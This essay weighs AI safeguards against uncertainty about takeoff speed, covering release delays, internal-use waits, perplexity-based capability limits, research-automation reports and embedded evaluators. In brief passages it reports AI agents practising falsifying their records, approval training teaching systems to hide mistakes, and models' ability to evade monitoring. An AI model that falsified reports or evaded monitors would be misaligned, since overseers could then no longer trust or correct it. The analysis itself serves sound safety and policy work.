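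People may also disagree about where risk lies because they have different lengths of time in mind. The two groups studied by Rosenberg and colleagues disagreed enormously about AI risk this century but much less about the next thousand years, over which the worried group gave a 40% chance of very bad outcomes from AI and the sceptics 30%. Similarly, an official planning for the next three years may focus on a handful of AI companies, while a historian thinking about the next fifty may focus on institutions, even if both expect the same takeoff.

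Researchers could separate these explanations by asking people how likely a fast takeoff is, and what share of the risk would be internal in a fast takeoff and in a slow one. Suppose Ana gives an 80% chance of a fast takeoff and Ben gives 20%, and both think the total risk is the same at either speed. If both also think that 70% of the risk would be internal in a fast takeoff and 30% in a slow one, Ana's overall estimate of the internal share is 62% and Ben's is 38%, and the whole difference comes from their disagreement about takeoff speed.

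But if Ben puts only 40% inside companies in a fast takeoff and 10% in a slow one, Ben's overall figure is 16%, 46 points below Ana's. If Ben accepted Ana's forecast of takeoff speed, that figure would rise to 34%. The remaining 28-point gap would have to come from something else, such as their views on alignment or on how well companies keep secrets.

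## Choosing safeguards without knowing the speed

Ana thinks a fast takeoff is likely and Ben doesn't, but a regulator has to choose safeguards before anyone knows who is right. Some safeguards help at either speed, but others, most clearly delaying public release, help at one speed and do harm at the other.

### Delaying a public release

Suppose a company finishes a model that could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and a regulator tells it to wait six months before selling access. If progress is slow, the delay keeps the model away from criminals while the company improves its filters, and its internal models improve only a little. But if the model is already automating the company's research, the company could spend those six months building much better models that outsiders can't test. The delay then widens the gap between internal and public models when hidden faults matter most.

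In *Beware delaying public deployment*, Lifland tentatively recommends against delaying public release unless development and internal use slow down too. Public release gives outside safety researchers better models to study and to use in their work. These models could also help people understand events and coordinate a response. Lifland suspects that rules triggered by release, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, may do more harm than good by widening the gap between internal and public models, but is far from confident.

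The main objection is that early release helps people who want to misuse AI. Lifland accepts that delay probably prevents some misuse at first, but is less sure about later years. In the long run, the worst weapons may be ones that superintelligences invent. Protection against those would depend more on how well society had handled takeoff overall than on particular defences against viruses or hacking. Lifland therefore thinks delay would probably do more harm than good.

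The answer may also differ between biology and computer security. Lifland thinks attackers probably have a bigger advantage in biology, but he also thinks a model can refuse dangerous biology requests without hindering defenders much. A developer might therefore be able to release a model with strict biology filters instead of withholding it. Filters hinder defenders more in computer security, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to help it analyse the July attack.

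Another option is to hold back every model long enough that defenders always have better AI than attackers. Lifland thinks this could be the best strategy against catastrophic misuse over the next few years. But it would be expensive and require discipline, and society would be poorly prepared if a much more capable model suddenly became public. In a fast takeoff, holding models back would also give the developer a large advantage over everyone else.

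Lifland tentatively thinks Anthropic should have released Claude Mythos soon after training it, because the model did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. This is a high bar for delay, since a series of attacks on hospitals could kill many people without being a global catastrophe. Someone could therefore share Lifland's view of takeoff and still favour a short delay. Lifland also accepts that delaying release could be a useful first step towards delaying internal use.

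### A break-even calculation

Suppose delaying a release prevents 2 units of harm if takeoff is slow and adds 3 units if it is fast. If p is the chance of a fast takeoff, the delay prevents 2(1 − p) − 3p = 2 − 5p units of harm on average, so it reduces expected harm only if p is below 40%.

These units are invented, and nobody has measured either effect. If the delay added 8 units in a fast takeoff instead of 3, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of a fast takeoff was below 20%. Under Davidson's 2023 estimate of a 25% chance that takeoff would last less than a year, the delay would be worthwhile with the first set of numbers but not with the second. People who agree about takeoff speed can therefore still disagree about the delay because they estimate its effects differently.

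Slowing internal use as well could change the answer. If this cut the added harm in a fast takeoff from 3 units to 0.5, the delay would reduce expected harm as long as the chance of a fast takeoff was below 80%. This is the reasoning behind Lifland's condition.

Learning the speed would also help, but only if it happened before the decision. With the original numbers and a 40% chance of a fast takeoff, delaying and releasing are equally good. A regulator who knew the speed would delay only in a slow takeoff, which would prevent 2 units of harm 60% of the time. Information that revealed the speed would therefore be worth up to 1.2 units on average.

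### Reports and outside evaluators

Much of this information exists only inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring standard reports on research automation. Companies would report how they divide research spending among staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. These figures would improve estimates of r. Companies would also report AI's share of research contributions and how quickly their algorithms become more efficient. A sharp rise in both could be an early sign of an intelligence explosion. Other reports would cover incidents and how companies decide to expand internal use.

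Incident reports would also be useful in a slow takeoff, since the failures of 2026 did not require an intelligence explosion. But reports from AI companies would reveal little about how much hospitals or ministries depend on AI, so a government that expected a slow takeoff would also need reports from such organisations.

Reporting can reveal commercial secrets. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Chan's co-authors, published some of the company's internal measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* despite worrying that they would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Confidential reports to a regulator would reduce this risk, but outsiders could not check them.

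Companies can also misjudge their own systems. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that independent evaluators could test models before internal use, or work inside the company as nuclear inspectors do at power plants. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators. He wants the law to require evaluators with access similar to an employee's.

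Such access lets outsiders look for faults in a model without making it available to criminals. This is useful at either speed, but only partly replaces public release. Lifland guesses that limited release misses most of the benefits, partly because the wider public doesn't see what the model can do. Each extra person with access is also a possible source of leaks.

### Waiting before internal use

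A company can also delay internal use. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued for slower capability progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Anthropic has since adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer over time. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) reports that Anthropic also proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days and has postponed pretraining of its next model until January 2027.

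Unlike a delayed release, this wait doesn't widen the gap between internal and public models. If Anthropic released a model at the start of the wait, outsiders could look for faults in it before it helped build its successor.

But two weeks may be too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the commitment inadequate and considers a case in which self-improvement takes six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would add only 84 days, compared with about a year and a half for six 90-day waits. Finding faults can also take longer than two weeks, as it did with Mythos 5. The commitment covers only the new model, so research can continue with older ones.

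### Limits on capability

In November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Companies would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each limit. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they want limits even if alignment succeeds, because people might be unable to control a system they cannot begin to understand. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

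A limit on AI development would mainly help in a fast takeoff, because it restricts the models a company can build and not just the ones it can sell. It would help less in a slow takeoff, since businesses and governments could become dependent on models well below the limit. It could also delay benefits such as new medical treatments.

A limit requires a measure that companies can agree on. Eight days before the Altman and Brockman proposal, Pachocki had suggested using perplexity, along with other measurements. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Better models have lower perplexity, so companies would agree not to go below a certain value until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

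On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan calls loss, the logarithm of perplexity, "an excellent research tool", but objects to using it alone as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), summarises the objections.

Kaplan first objects that loss measures only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and misses improvements from later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

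Companies could also make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it would treat any text containing a Z as impossible, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from legitimate changes to training.

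Kaplan's remaining objection is that the limit would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last measure would be the most direct evidence about takeoff speed.

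Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to leading closed models, but if it does, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress, so a six-month takeoff would last no more than about a year. Larsen and colleagues think companies may already be able to develop a superhuman AI researcher without better pretraining.

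A limit can also let unused progress build up. If a company's training methods became twice as efficient every three months, a six-month limit would leave it with a fourfold improvement to use as soon as the limit ended. Delayed release creates a similar problem for the public, who may get several generations of progress at once. Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit because it would provide more time, but they would prefer to limit progress in training methods too.

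Limits could also concentrate power if a government enforced them unfairly. Chan and colleagues recommend developing ways to verify compliance, but warn that a government might slow research at every company except a favoured one. Such favouritism would be especially dangerous in a fast takeoff, when even a short lead could be decisive.

### Who will do the safety work

Takeoff speed also affects who will work on safety and what they can learn before dangerous systems arrive. In a fast takeoff, the danger of AI takeover may never look much more obvious than it does now, so people who already worry about it may have to do most of the research. In a slow takeoff, less dangerous systems would show many of the same faults earlier, and companies would pay many researchers to fix them. The people who already worry could then do more good by working on problems that companies were likely to miss.

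Companies have an obvious reason to use AI to check other AI systems' answers. A safety researcher who expected a slow takeoff might leave developing the first version to them and instead study where the method would fail with much more capable systems.

This division of work depends on faults being visible. Companies fix what customers complain about, so the remaining faults may be the ones nobody notices. Training a system to win people's approval can also teach it to hide its mistakes. The Hugging Face attack was a visible warning, and OpenAI paused some training afterwards. But the agents had also practised falsifying their records, so a later warning could be harder to see.

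Some research also takes years however many people work on it. If the necessary research takes eleven years, even a slow takeoff of ten years is too short to finish it. Starting difficult research early is therefore useful whether takeoff is fast or slow, although some of it will turn out to be unnecessary.

### Measures that help at either speed

Chan and colleagues also recommend preparing society for an intelligence explosion before there is clear evidence of one, because laws and physical defences can take years to put in place. Their suggestions include emergency plans for a loss of control or mass unemployment, better medical defences against engineered viruses, and AI tools that help citizens detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI. Most of this would also be useful in a slow takeoff, and the medical defences could help against natural pandemics.

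| Measure | Effect in a fast takeoff | Effect in a slow takeoff | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying release alone | Widens the internal-public gap | Reduces misuse for a time | Lost revenue and less outside testing |
| Waiting before internal use | More time to find faults before models build successors | Similar, but less urgent | Slower research |
| Limiting capability | Slows progress if companies can't evade the limit | Does little about dependence on existing AI | Delayed benefits |
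| Reporting on research automation | Early warning | Better information about internal incidents | Staff time and possible leaks |
| Embedded evaluators | Can find faults before models build successors | Can find faults before release | Salaries and security risks |
| Emergency plans and medical defences | Ready when there is no time to prepare | Reduce harm from misuse and accidents | Public money |
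| Using more AI in government | Faster decisions | Faster decisions, but growing dependence | Loss of staff expertise |

The last measure in the table comes from Chan and colleagues, who want governments to integrate AI safely into policymaking so that they can respond faster. In a fast takeoff, a ministry without good AI might not respond until after the important decisions had been made. But if takeoff is slow, the measure could backfire, because a ministry could spend years handing over work until nobody there could do it without AI. This is part of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. The ministry could keep enough trained staff to take the work back, but it would have to pay them every year, even if it never needed them.
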